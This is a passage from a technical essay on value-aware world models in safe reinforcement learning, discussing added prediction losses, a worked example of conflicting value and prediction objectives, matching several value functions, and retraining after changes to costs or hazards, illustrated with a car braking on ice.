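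Training the cost predictor for longer cannot recover the temperature, so the engineer has to retrain the encoder on recordings that include it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes value-aware models in general as correct about value even when they are wrong about the full observation. The grid-world task, in which an irrelevant signal came to identify a hazard, showed how much such an error can matter. No published experiment appears to add a new cost, or move a hazard, after training a decision-aware model with a separate cost limit.

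A likelihood model that predicts every sensor reading would still include temperature, so the engineer would need only a new cost predictor. But the model's errors also carry over to every new task. For example, the one-constant braking model overestimates braking on ice whatever the budget.

### Adding a prediction loss

A designer can try to keep the advantages of both approaches by adding a prediction loss to a value loss. The added loss can compare predicted observations with real ones, or predicted latent states with the encodings of real next states. Only comparing observations directly encourages the model to keep information such as brake temperature. A latent-consistency loss can favour dropping the temperature, because the model then has less to predict.

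The two losses can also pull a deterministic model in different directions. For a next latent state $z'$, squared prediction error favours the average state $\mathbb{E}[z']$, while the value loss favours a state whose value is $\mathbb{E}[V(z')]$. As Voelcker and colleagues show in their 2025 paper, the two agree only when

$$V\big(\mathbb{E}[z']\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[V(z')\big].$$

This holds if the next state is certain or the value is a linear function of the latent state plus a constant. Suppose instead that the next state is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and its cost value is $z^2$. The average cost value is 0.5, but the average state has a cost value of only 0.25. If the two squared errors have equal weight, the model minimizes

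$$(z^2-0.5)^2 + (z-0.5)^2.$$

The minimum is at $z=0.63$, where the cost is 0.40. The model therefore underestimates the cost by about a fifth, even with unlimited data.

Ablations show that a latent-consistency loss can still be useful. *λ-models* (2023) combined value, latent and reward losses, and found that without stabilizing losses, the iterative value-aware loss diverged completely on higher-dimensional tasks. The 2025 paper also needed the consistency loss for its humanoid robots, but its value loss stayed stable without it, perhaps because the architectures differed.

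Reconstructing full observations has had less consistent results, hurting SPOWL but helping SafeDreamer. Those tests and the ablations of the consistency loss all used the original tasks, so none measured whether the added loss helps after the policy, task or constraint changes. Reconstruction could lower reward at first and still be worthwhile if a later constraint depends on information it preserves.

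Combining likelihood with return may not be enough either. Sharma and colleagues report that an earlier method of this kind, which kept return high under one fixed reward, did not generalize to very different rewards.

### Matching more value functions

A model can match values from several stages of training instead of predicting everything. This would help if the car's policy alternated between early and late braking. Late braking gives ice a high weight, but after a few crashes the policy returns to braking at 60 metres, and the weight falls back to zero. The model can then lose its accuracy on ice, and the policy may brake late again. Like the repeated rounds of identification and control design, this cycle may never settle. Keeping the old cost value function in the loss would preserve the weight on ice, though it could not prevent the first crashes.

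Dabney and colleagues provide some support for this approach by showing that features able to represent past value functions can also approximate future ones well. An Atari agent that learned past value functions as an additional task achieved about twice the original agent's average and median scores. These experiments tested the features used to estimate value, not a dynamics model. In *VIPer*, Abachi, Voelcker and colleagues proposed extending the idea to value-aware models and analysed linear and tabular cases, but they provided no experimental results, according to the 2025 paper.

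For a constrained task, a designer could save policies trained under several budgets and train the model to match the reward and cost values of each. This should make the model more useful when the budget changes, but it requires more capacity. It also doesn't help with a new cost unless one of the matched values happens to depend on the same information.

### Retraining after a change

Retraining is most practical when the engineer knows about the change in advance and can prepare for it before the new policy runs. A tighter budget requires a new multiplier, new weights and a new check of the safety margin. If a hazard moves, retraining requires data from its new surroundings. A new cost function may require a new encoder.

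An unannounced change is harder to handle because someone first has to notice it. If the car's crash rate rises from one in a thousand approaches to one in a hundred, there is still a 37% chance of no crash in the next 100 approaches. Waiting for violations therefore delays retraining and allows harm in the meantime. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (2026) instead adapts the constraints to detected and predicted changes in conditions. Its safety arguments require accurate detection and prediction, correctly constructed constraints, a valid conversion of the budget into thresholds, and at least one safe action still available to the agent.

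A cautious fallback policy can give the engineer time to retrain, but it also has to be safe under the new conditions. For example, a driver who always brakes 40 metres from a wall stops well short of it on a dry road but hits it on ice.
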